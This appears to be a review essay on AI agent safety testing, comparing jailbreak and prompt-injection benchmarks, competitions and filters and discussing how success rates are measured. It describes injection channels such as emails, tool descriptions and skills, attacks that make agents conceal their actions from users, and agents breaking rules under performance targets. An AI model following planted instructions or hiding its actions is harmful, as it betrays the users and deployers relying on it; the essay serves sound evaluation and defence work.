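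Unweighted scores make models easier to compare. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models in *HELM Safety*. A school and a law firm would need different weights, so a weighted score from one would mean little to the other. Fixed tests can also reveal changes over time. *AIR-Bench 2024* found that successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer of the requests that OpenAI's policies prohibited, with the average refusal rate falling from above 60% to below 40%. The reviewers suggest reporting weighted frequencies alongside the raw rates, which would keep these comparisons possible.

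Using the same prompts and the same judge does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems actually succeed 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the expected scores are 60% and 46%. Even with a perfect judge, the comparison would hold only for the attacks in the test.

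### Searching a fixed list harder

Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that automated red-teaming will not solve the problem of missing attackers, even though software can try far more attacks than people can. He accepts that automated attackers find more vulnerabilities than humans on standard benchmarks, and at lower cost. But these benchmarks measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a set of harms that developers chose beforehand.

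Gaikwad's argument has three steps. The people who build a test specify its harms, attacks and settings, and their choices reflect their own language, laws and institutions. The resulting test rarely finds harms they left out. An automated attacker that works from the same specification cannot detect the omission, because noticing it usually takes familiarity with a place where the missing harm occurs. Gaikwad is mainly concerned with languages and countries, but the same reasoning applies to classes of attacker. For example, a program that only rewrites user prompts will not discover that a stranger could attack by sending an email, however many prompts it tries.

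The third step is nearly true by definition when the search is confined to a fixed list, but it doesn't show that automation can never add to the list. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reports that an earlier project, in which language models wrote the tests, found failures that nobody had anticipated. So whether testers may add new entries could matter more than whether they are human or automated.

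#### Cash machines and drug trials

Gaikwad supports his argument with two precedents. The first is Anderson's 1993 paper *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, which examined how criminals actually defrauded cash machines. Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals while serving as an expert for customers suing British banks. The machines' designers had planned for attackers as skilled as a government signals agency and had assumed that banks would install and run the equipment correctly.

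Most of the fraud exploited much simpler weaknesses. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 staff that issued cards and PINs through its branches could expect about two thefts by employees every working day. In one case, a contractor lent a bank a laptop for setting up a secret key, and the laptop recorded the key. Of the sophisticated weaknesses that worried the industry most, only two had led to losses, and both could equally be considered installation mistakes.

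Anderson's account contains two of the four errors above. One is a wrong pass, because governments certified products as secure against technical attacks while banks used them to build systems with security holes. The other is effort directed at the wrong threat model, because most computer security research went into problems "of marginal relevance to real needs".

Gaikwad argues that the evaluators made this mistake because they were mathematicians and looked for mathematical attacks. Anderson puts more weight on secrecy. Airlines investigate crashes in public, whereas banks and governments hid their failures, so designers never learned what went wrong. His paper therefore supports better incident reporting at least as strongly as it supports recruiting different evaluators. Gaikwad adds that researchers with other backgrounds later discovered attacks that measure a device's timing or disturb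 its hardware. But those researchers published at leading cryptography conferences, so they weren't complete outsiders.

The second precedent is drug testing. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a guideline that excluded women of childbearing potential from most early-phase trials. It reversed this in 1993 amid concern that drug development gave too little information about effects in women, according to FDA's *Evaluation of Sex Differences in Clinical Investigations* (2025). GAO's *Women's Health*, a report by Congress's auditors, had added to the pressure from outside the agency by calling for explicit guidance on including women.

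This history is more complicated than Gaikwad's version, in which trial data came from a mostly male population until the new guideline made inclusion a standing expectation. According to an FDA account of a later workshop, the agency's commissioner said that women's share of trial participants had generally matched the prevalence of the disease. The problem was that researchers did not routinely analyse the results by sex. *Twenty years and still counting* also explains that the 1993 guideline allowed representative inclusion but did not require it. Unanalysed results can be a problem in AI testing too, because a benchmark that includes third-party attacks can still hide a weakness to them if it reports only a single average.

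*Sex and the basic scientist* (Sandberg and Verbalis, 2013) reports that eight of ten drugs withdrawn in the US between 1997 and 2000 had harmed mainly women. This fits Gaikwad's account but doesn't prove it, because more women than men may have taken some of these drugs, such as the appetite suppressants.

He also cites pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concludes that dangerously low oxygen that the devices miss is likely more common in Black patients than in white patients. It found too little evidence to conclude firmly how much this worsens their treatment.

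#### What would count against the argument

Gaikwad names three results that would count against him:

- An automated attacker restricted to an English-centred list finds harms specific to non-Western settings as often as evaluators from those settings do.
- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and countries.
- Incident reports show no bias by language or access, and developers fix harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English.

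His own small experiment comparing English with five other languages is a first test of the second prediction. The first prediction is harder to test fairly, because the result depends on what "restricted" means. An attacker that may use only the listed harms can hardly succeed, but one that may interpret a broad entry such as "harassment" freely might find a good deal.

The third prediction concerns the most practical defence of narrow tests, that developers can repair a system after release. No list of attacks is complete, so a developer can test for the known ones, watch what happens after release and add any the list missed. Software is also much quicker to fix than a drug or a medical device. Gaikwad agrees that such repairs work and thinks they may explain why attacks in other languages now succeed less often than in 2023.

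Benchmarks can also be updated to cover missing risks. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) adds 21 risks from regulations issued since 2024, including autonomous cyberattacks and the theft of a model's parameters, and tests models in four languages. The update covers more harms, but it still scores how far a model refuses a risky prompt and doesn't include a third party who plants instructions for the model to follow.

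Repair depends on someone noticing the harm and reporting it. Gaikwad points out that public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news. A company may also never find out that an attack has made its assistant forward invoices to a stranger.

Anderson describes how badly reporting can fail when the organisation receiving complaints does not want to believe them. British banks told customers who disputed withdrawals that they were lying or mistaken. A government minister put errors at no more than two in three million transactions. Under pressure from a lawsuit, the official figure rose in stages to one in 34,000, and Anderson's own guess was one in 10,000. A developer who relied on the banks' reports would have fixed very little.

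### Whether safety belongs to the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether testing a model alone can establish safety. In their March 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model.

The main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that lures the recipient to a malicious website. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the fraudster need not show the model the linked page. A model could avoid helping only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also block honest marketing. Disinformation raises the same difficulty, because someone can ask for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context afterwards. Training a model to refuse more will therefore block innocent requests while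 still missing harmful ones.

Suppose the company in the invented example stops the email assistant from sending anything to outside addresses, and this cuts the loss from each successful third-party attack from 20 units to 1. A's total falls from 4,200 to 400 and B's from 1,300 to 540. Both now meet the limit of 1,000, and A is the better choice after all. Testing the two models alone could not have revealed this, because the result depends on a permission that the deployer sets.

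*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two traditions. Downstream safety concerns a system in a particular use, as when safety engineers assess a self-driving car for the roads, speed limits and weather it will face. Work on the most advanced AI models usually concerns upstream safety, meaning dangers that don't depend on a particular application, such as a model explaining how to make bombs.

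*AIR-Bench 2024* acknowledges that it treats the model as the entire system, although real systems may include human oversight or other checks. One of its prompts asks a bank's assistant to decide whether a customer qualifies for a $50,000 loan, and the scoring counts a refusal as the safe response. An answer might do no harm at a bank where an employee checks every decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mostly about misuse, and they think its argument applies "less strongly" to prompt injection. One reason may be that markers give the email assistant some of the relevant context by showing which text came from a message. They also accept that models should always refuse to produce some material, such as child sexual abuse images. They still want red-teaming, but to give early warning of what attackers can do, and with outside organisations in charge, since a developer has little reason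 to look hard for misuse that it can't prevent by changing the model.

A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The original essay includes exceptions, so the two pieces disagree less than their titles suggest.

Narrow tests are easiest to defend when they are one of several kinds of test. Engineers test a brake before they test the car, and the brake test doesn't have to cover icy roads. A developer can measure once how often jailbreaks and planted instructions succeed against a model, and every deployer can use the results. Each deployer then has to supply what the developer cannot know, such as how much outside mail reaches the assistant and how much harm a leaked invoice would do. The deployer also has to test the finished system,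 because the system's permissions and filters can change the success rates.

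## Experiments that move the attack from the user to a third party

A developer can measure how often a model complies with harmful requests from its users and, separately, how often it obeys instructions planted by a third party. Experiments are needed to find out whether the first rate predicts the second. Two benchmarks from 2024 made such experiments possible. AgentHarm tests harmful requests from the user, while AgentDojo pairs a harmless request with an attack placed in the material that the agent reads.

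### How AgentHarm and AgentDojo work

AgentHarm, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, extends the usual jailbreak test to agents. The user requests a harmful task with several steps, such as fraud, and the agent has simulated tools for carrying it out. A language model helps judge whether the agent refused and whether it completed the task. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed 48 to 55% of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak and 73% with a ready-made jailbreak template, so a malicious user in 2024 needed little skill.

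AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.) simulates a bank, a travel agency, a Slack workspace, and an office with email, calendar and files. It has 97 user tasks, such as summarising the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as getting the agent to email out a security code. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. Each case places the attacker's instruction in something the agent will read while doing the user's task.

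After each run, a short program inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to check whether the user got what they asked for and, separately, whether the attacker did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too. *SecOPD* (2026) uses a version of the benchmark with 949 pairs, and the additions are all in the office setting.

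In the 2024 tests, the strongest single attack message succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases, but the rate varied widely. It was 92% in the Slack setting, where the attacker controls much of what the tools return. In the travel setting, the attack never achieved one of its goals, because that goal required two unrelated malicious acts and the agent often managed only one. More capable models were generally easier to attack, probably because weaker models failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

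A simple defence cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. Before reading any outside data, the agent picked the tools it needed for the user's request, and it could use no others. An assistant asked only to summarise email, for example, could not send any. But the defence did not help in the 17% of test cases where the user's own task required the tools the attacker wanted.

The original attack messages have since become much less effective. *GRAD* (2026) reports that when AgentDojo was run against an undefended agent based on DeepSeek Flash, one attack in 70 succeeded, although the planted text reached the agent every time. This is good evidence that the agent resists a published attack, but much weaker evidence that it would resist one written specifically for it.

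### Both attacks on the same agents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacked eight agents both as the user and as a third party. They built working imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and a program that writes attacks. The program tries an attack, checks whether the harm occurred in the imitation service, and revises the attack up to ten times.

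The program tuned its attacks on an agent that ran GPT-5.1, and the team kept attacks that worked. They then replayed the collection on the eight agents, with 1,998 tasks in which a third party attacks an honest user's agent and 1,878 in which the user is the attacker. Each agent is a model plus a framework, the software that runs the model and gives it tools.

| Framework | Model | Success of third-party attacks | Success of user attacks |
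|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| OpenAI Agents | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| OpenAI Agents | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI Agents | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% |

Malicious users succeeded more often than third parties against seven of the eight agents. This isn't good evidence that users are the greater danger, because the two sets of tasks have different harmful goals and some of the user attacks also rely on planted content. Both sets consist of attacks that had already succeeded against GPT-5.1, so an agent may score badly partly because it resembles GPT-5.1.

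The order of the agents is more informative than the levels. The two columns rank them in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.79, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. So for these eight agents, a test with malicious users would have been a decent rough guide to resistance against third parties. The largest exception is Gemini 3 Pro, which ranks fifth against users and last against third parties.

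The guide is unreliable when a buyer cares about only one kind of work. On coding tasks, user attacks against OpenClaw succeeded 77.9% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 32.9% with GPT-5.2. The order reverses for third-party attacks, which succeeded 9.5% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 65.3% with GPT-5.2. As in the invented choice between models A and B, a company that tested only for malicious users would choose GPT-5.2 for its programmers, and third-party attacks would then succeed nearly seven times as often as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

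Vulnerability also depends on the framework. GPT-5.2 was less vulnerable to both attacks in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's own framework, which supports the view that testing a model alone is not enough to determine how safe the finished product is.

#### Emails, tools and skills

A third party can reach an agent through several channels, some more dangerous than others. Chen and colleagues compared instructions planted in the agent's surroundings, such as emails and web pages, with instructions in its tool descriptions and skills. A skill is a packaged set of instructions an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Attacks through tools and skills consistently succeeded more often. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat an email as coming from outside and a tool description as part of their own set-up.

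For the company with the email assistant, this makes the software supplier a more serious threat per attempt than the sender of a hostile message. But a stranger can send an email with almost no effort, while getting a poisoned skill onto the company's system takes more work. OpenClaw was also far less susceptible to poisoned tools than the OpenAI and Google frameworks, so which channel is more dangerous depends on the product.

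Some attacks combine channels. In one, the attacker uses a calendar note to get the agent to work through a to-do list in a shared document, and uses messages elsewhere to add items to the list. Each item looks harmless, but together they make the agent send money to the attacker. AgentDojo cannot represent such an attack well because it appends a complete malicious instruction to a tool's output, a method that Chen and colleagues call unrealistic.

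In a baseline check, almost all the agents refused when given the harmful goals in plain words, with no optimised attack, and the success rate was close to zero. The rates in the table therefore depend heavily on how much work went into the attacks.

### A competition with human attackers

Automated attackers use techniques that somebody has already given them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead reports on attacks by people competing for a $40,000 prize pool. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran the competition with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded.

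Each scenario starts partway through an honest user's conversation with an agent. The participant controls one piece of outside content, such as an email or a comment in a code repository, and tries to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In one example, the user asks whether any urgent email has arrived, and a fake marketing message gets the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read. In nearly all the scenarios, the agent's reply must also hide what happened, so that the user leaves satisfied.

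Participants hijacked every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results did not replicate the 2024 finding that more capable models are easier to hijack. Across the 13 models, higher scores on a difficult science test were associated with slightly lower attack success, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Among Anthropic's three models, the most capable was the hardest to hijack.

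Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The few that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an openly downloadable model, worked on Opus 4.5. An outsider who can practise only on a weak free model would apparently gain little against the strongest one. Against weaker models, an attacker can reuse a successful template with little effort. One participant's template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

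Unlike a real stranger, the participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. The percentages do not establish an upper bound, however, because the denominator includes clumsy first tries, and attempts that participants never submitted for judging count as failures. A skilled attacker who submits only a polished attempt could do better than 8.5%.

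Most models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, and all 13 predate the current generation. The ordering could well look different today.

### Why success rates differ so much between studies

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each have three quite different success rates within this one competition.

| What the percentage counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
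| Replayed attacks that succeeded, all of which had beaten some model before | 2.5% | 45% |
| Scenarios that at least one participant broke | 35.1% (13 of 37) | 100% |

A deployer estimating expected harm needs a rate per attempt, like the one in the first row. The last row is more relevant to a deployer who fears one catastrophic leak from a determined attacker. The rates in DecodingTrust-Agent are most like those in the middle row, since that benchmark also replays attacks that have already worked on some target. This helps explain why they run to tens of percent while the competition's headline figures stay in single digits.

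#### Attacks written for the target

The clearest evidence that the attacker's effort matters comes from a US government experiment published in January 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks, would also resist an attack designed for it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how CAISI staff and their British counterparts developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and then tried them on others they had set aside. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

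The final test used tasks that the attackers had not practised on, so the increase cannot come from attacks fitted to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking settings. A buyer who saw only the 11% would have concluded that the model was fairly safe against strangers, but the figure was low mostly because the attack was old.

The attacker's knowledge also affects how often an attack succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues found that addressing the agent's user by the correct name barely helped the attack, while using the wrong name cut its success rate from 45.8% to 23.2%.

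#### Repeated attempts

CAISI also repeated attacks for five attacker goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The average reached only 80%, so attacks must be much less likely to succeed on some combinations of task and goal than on others, and repetition helps an attacker mainly on the more vulnerable ones.

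Whether a real attacker gets 25 attempts depends on the deployment. An attacker who sends marketing email can try every day, while one who has to slip text into a signed contract may get only one chance.

#### What counts as a success

The competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent also hid it, which lowered the measured success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the conditions for its reply. The 16% figure is the relevant one for a company whose invoices have gone to a stranger, unless somebody reads the reply in time to limit the damage.

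Agents sometimes carry out a harmful action and then refuse it. Chen and colleagues often saw this with the OpenAI and Google frameworks, perhaps because those agents issue several tool commands in one batch before considering each one. *Agent Security Bench*, another test of attacks on agents, counts such a case as a success for the attacker. According to *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), between 5% and 28% of the benchmark's recorded successes include a refusal. Counting these cases is surely right if the agent has already sent the file, but a refusal may still matter if it stops the next step of a longer attack.

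The criteria for a successful attack also vary in strictness. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports AgentDojo results under two rules. The strict rule requires the agent to achieve the attacker's exact goal, with the right recipient or amount, while the relaxed rule also counts failed attempts. The study counts an attack as successful if any one of several templates works on a pair of tasks, which gives a higher success rate than averaging over the templates would.

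#### Which scenarios the testers chose

CAISI's five attack goals ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to copying the user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Success varied greatly between the goals, and CAISI singled out running a malicious program as both easy to induce and very damaging.

Attack success also varies by setting. In the competition, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents that called tools for jobs such as shopping and home automation, compared with 2.51% against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the rate was lower for coding agents because their conversations, which came from real sessions, looked more like the models' safety training. Chen and colleagues found email, messaging and calendar services more exposed than payment and shopping services. An email assistant is therefore among the worse cases, and an average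 over 14 kinds of work probably understates its risk.

### A safety filter built for the wrong attacker

The experiments so far test agents, but deployers also buy filters, which are separate programs that check an agent's actions before they run and block dangerous ones. A filter can have a narrow threat model too. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) tests a filter on misuse and then on injection.

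Their paper is about damage to the "owner", which is their word for the deployer. In their definition, an agent's actions cause owner-harm if they leave the world in a state that the owner values less than the state before:

U(state after) < U(state before), with at least one of the agent's actions among the causes

Here U is the value that the owner places on a state. The definition requires neither an attacker nor a broken rule, so it covers an agent that deletes a folder by mistake. Zhang and Jiang call the harm indirect when an adversary has manipulated the agent, as in prompt injection. They sort owner-harm into eight categories:

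- leaked credentials, such as passwords
- exposed infrastructure
- exposed private data
- leaks of commercially sensitive relationships, such as client lists
- destroyed data or other assets
- data smuggled out through permitted tools
- lasting control of the agent by an attacker
- actions beyond what the owner authorised

Zhang and Jiang treat owner-harm separately because generic filters assess only the action and have no information about whom the owner trusts or what the owner has authorised.

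#### From 100% to 14.8%

The filter combines fixed rules with a language model that judges doubtful cases. On AgentHarm it blocked all 176 harmful scenarios and none of the 176 harmless ones. On AgentDojo it blocked four of the 27 attacker goals, or 14.8%. With so few goals, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 33%, still far below the 100% on AgentHarm.

Zhang and Jiang attribute the filter's collapse to its rules rather than to any inherent difficulty in recognising attacks by third parties. As a control, they asked a general-purpose language model, with no special rules, whether each planned action was potentially harmful. It flagged 62.7% of the AgentHarm cases and 59.3% of the AgentDojo cases (16 of 27), so the third-party attacks were hardly more difficult for it to recognise.

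Zhang and Jiang derived the filter's rules from AgentHarm, where harmful agents run scripts and open suspicious files. The rules did not cover the tools that AgentDojo's agents use to send money, send email and change calendars. On their own, the rules blocked one of the 27 goals. The filter's perfect score on AgentHarm is also less impressive than it looks, because the filter was tested on the same benchmark its rules came from.

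The control also has weaknesses. The general model received the agent's planned action in AgentHarm but the attacker's injected instruction in AgentDojo. This probably made the AgentDojo cases easier, because an instruction to send a stranger the user's bank details may look more suspicious than the resulting payment or email. The question's reference to harm "to the user" may also have lowered the AgentHarm score, since the victims in AgentHarm are other people. The model wrongly flagged 16% of AgentHarm's harmless cases, and Zhang and Jiang give no matching figure for AgentDojo. With 16 successes out of 27, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 41% to 75%, so the two scores could be close by chance.

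The control supports the narrower conclusion that this filter failed on AgentDojo largely because its rules described different tools. It does not show that misuse and injection are equally easy to detect in general. For example, one AgentDojo goal is to make the agent recommend a particular hotel, and a filter that monitors tool use would have nothing to block.

Zhang and Jiang expected that telling the filter what the user had asked for would help, since it could then compare the request with the action. In a pilot with 12 AgentDojo tasks, the detection rate instead fell to 8.3%, or one case. They think the filter needs an explicit step to make this comparison and estimate that adding one could raise detection to 40–60%, but nobody has tested that estimate.

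### Twelve models on four benchmarks

DecodingTrust-Agent found broadly similar rankings for attacks by users and by third parties, but Li and colleagues concluded that models' safety rankings on four benchmarks are essentially unrelated. They ran 12 models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which also tests planted instructions, and took published scores for the same models on ODCV-Bench, where performance targets give the agent an incentive to break rules.

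Their main statistic is Kendall's W, which measures how far several rankings agree. Rank the models on each test, add up each model's ranks, and see how much the totals vary. If the tests agree, the same models collect low ranks every time and the totals spread widely. Without ties, the formula is

W = 12S ÷ (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of tests, n the number of models, and S the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 1 when all the rankings match. For four unrelated rankings it averages 0.25. Li and colleagues obtained 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results.

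A value that far below 0.25 suggests that one ranking may run against the others, and AgentDojo's does. In this test, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the safest models on AgentHarm, have an attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20, the least safe of the 11 models on every other test, has the lowest rate.

#### Is the AgentDojo column upside down?

A misunderstanding of the word "security" may explain this. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as 1 minus AgentDojo's security score, which is correct if a high score means the agent resisted. But Debenedetti and colleagues wrote the security check to test whether the attacker's goal had been met. Invariant Labs, which helped develop AgentDojo, also describes security as "whether an attacker can achieve their goal". If the score counts successful attacks, subtracting it from 1 gives the share of attacks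 that failed.

Li and colleagues appear to have used the British government's version of Debenedetti and colleagues' benchmark, whose documentation makes such a slip easy. It defines security as "Whether the agent avoided executing the attacker's malicious goal (targeted attack success rate)", which is contradictory because the attack success rate rises when the agent executes that goal.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo as printed | AgentDojo if reversed | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
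|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 60% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 92% | 8% | 42% | 16% |

(All figures are rates of unsafe behaviour, so lower is safer.)

The printed figures are hard to believe for other reasons. With the same software, its standard attack succeeded 8.5% of the time against the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% of the time against GPT-4o. To reach 100%, Opus 4.6 would have had to carry out every planted instruction correctly, including ones that require several steps, while obeying none of InjecAgent's 50. Li and colleagues argue that very capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, and point out that models rank similarly across most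 of AgentDojo's settings. That consistency doesn't support the figures, because the rankings would agree equally well if all of them were reversed.

Llama 4 Maverick fits the reversal less well. It was by far the most vulnerable model on InjecAgent, but reversing the AgentDojo column would make it one of the more resistant models on that benchmark. This might be because a weak agent can try to obey an attacker and fail to complete the task, but that is a guess.

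Reversing AgentDojo would raise W from about 0.19 to 0.56, recalculated from the table's rounded scores with a correction for ties. Agreement as strong as 0.56 would arise by chance only about once in 70 times. Grok 4.20 would then be the least safe of the 11 models on all four tests.

Much of that agreement would come from Grok alone. The other ten models all scored 0% on InjecAgent, so that test cannot rank them. On the remaining three tests, W for those ten is 0.48, and unrelated rankings would produce a value that high about one time in six. Even with the column reversed, the evidence for a general ordering from safe to unsafe would be weak.

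The reversal is likely but unproven. The scoring code, or the run summaries that Li and colleagues have released, could show whether it happened. Until someone checks them, the W of 0.10 is poor evidence that safety rankings are unrelated, and 0.56 is no better evidence that they agree.

Results can also differ between tests other than AgentDojo. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6% of the harmful tasks that users asked for in AgentHarm, but broke rules in 45% of the ODCV-Bench runs. A buyer who had tested only for malicious users would have had no warning of the rule-breaking.

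## Experiments that change the length, language or medium of the conversation

A tester can keep the user as the attacker but make the conversation longer, switch it to another language, or hold it through speech, pictures or a different product. Ideally an experiment would change only one of these and keep the model, the request and the judge the same. Most experiments change something else as well, so it takes some work to tell which change caused a result.

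### Long conversations with a hostile user

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of a language model play the assistant while another copy played a user who kept pursuing the same harmful request. They used three openly downloadable models and two opening requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one for dangerous information about weapons. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled each message safe or unsafe.

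Salmani and Lewis count messages from both sides, so their "depth 11" is the assistant's sixth reply and "depth 101" is its 51st. For the short conversations, they generated two versions of every message up to depth 11, which gives a tree of 2¹¹ = 2,048 complete conversations, and they built ten of these trees for each model and request. The tree doubles in size with each message, so for the long conversations they instead followed 2,500 single paths per model and request.

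| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Two thirds to three quarters of each decline had happened by the sixth reply. A test with six exchanges would therefore have caught most of the decline, while a single-turn test would have caught almost none.

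*MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that multi-turn attacks can look stronger only because they include more attempts. Extra attempts don't explain the results in this table, because it gives the share of safe replies at one point in the conversation. If every reply had a fixed 10% chance of being unsafe, about 99.5% of conversations would contain an unsafe reply by the 51st, but 90% of the 51st replies would still be safe.

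The decline might also have occurred because the user became more aggressive. To check, Salmani and Lewis looked at the classifier's labels for the simulated user's messages. The messages were generally labelled safer as the conversation went on, while the assistant's replies became less safe, so harsher wording in the latest message can't account for the decline. The check is limited because, as Salmani and Lewis acknowledge, a message such as "and what comes after that?" may look harmless while pursuing the same goal.

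The study doesn't claim that length alone causes the decline. As the conversation gets longer, the user's demands and the assistant's own replies also accumulate. The conversation continues after the first unsafe reply, so the 51st reply may follow dozens of unsafe ones. A cleaner test of length would put fifty harmless exchanges before the harmful request. The study also used only two requests, fairly small models and one automated judge.

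#### One conversation or many fresh starts

An attacker can make ten attempts within one conversation or start a new conversation for each. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on six models, using 200 harmful goals and at most ten rounds per attack. Plain requests obtained full compliance 3.1% of the time. An automated attacker that escalated gradually within a conversation raised this to about 28%. Another, which rewrote its request after each failure and sent it in a new conversation, reached about 75%.

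Repeated attempts alone can therefore succeed often, even when the model remembers nothing of the earlier ones. But the advantage of fresh attempts over gradual escalation depends on the attacking model. On a smaller set of 50 goals, a different attacking model raised the success rate of gradual escalation from 25% to 69%, and that of fresh attempts from 69% to 83%. The judge also read each reply separately, so it could miss harm that a gradual attack spreads across several replies.

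#### Very long contexts

The other way to study length is to add text without adding pressure. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded agents' tasks with extra text and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably. Some models refused significantly more often after a certain amount of padding. Grok 4 Fast supposedly handles 2 million tokens (words or parts of words), but its performance had dropped significantly by 100,000.

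More refusals are not necessarily an improvement, because the refusal rate does not distinguish an agent that refuses at once because it recognises a harmful task from one that starts the task and stops later. The padding results suggest that length alone has no consistent effect on refusals, which makes it less likely that the amount of text explains the steady decline under a hostile user.

### Signs of distress spread over a conversation

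Users who mean no harm can also have long conversations, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards may become less reliable in them. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether models notice distress that emerges gradually.

Three community mental health support workers helped write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each, a scripted user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend, over 21 exchanges. The user also mentions five worrying things, such as sleeping badly or avoiding people. In one version, all five come in the 21st message. In the other, one comes in each of messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Both versions are the same length, so the comparison isolates the effect of spreading the information out.

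Two of the support workers decided what kind of reply each scenario called for, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. A language model then graded the assistant's reply to message 21.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
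| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

A buyer who tested only with single messages would see a modest difference between Claude Sonnet 5 (68%) and GPT-5.5 (59%). When the signs were spread out, the gap was much larger, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 59% and GPT-5.5 at 3%.

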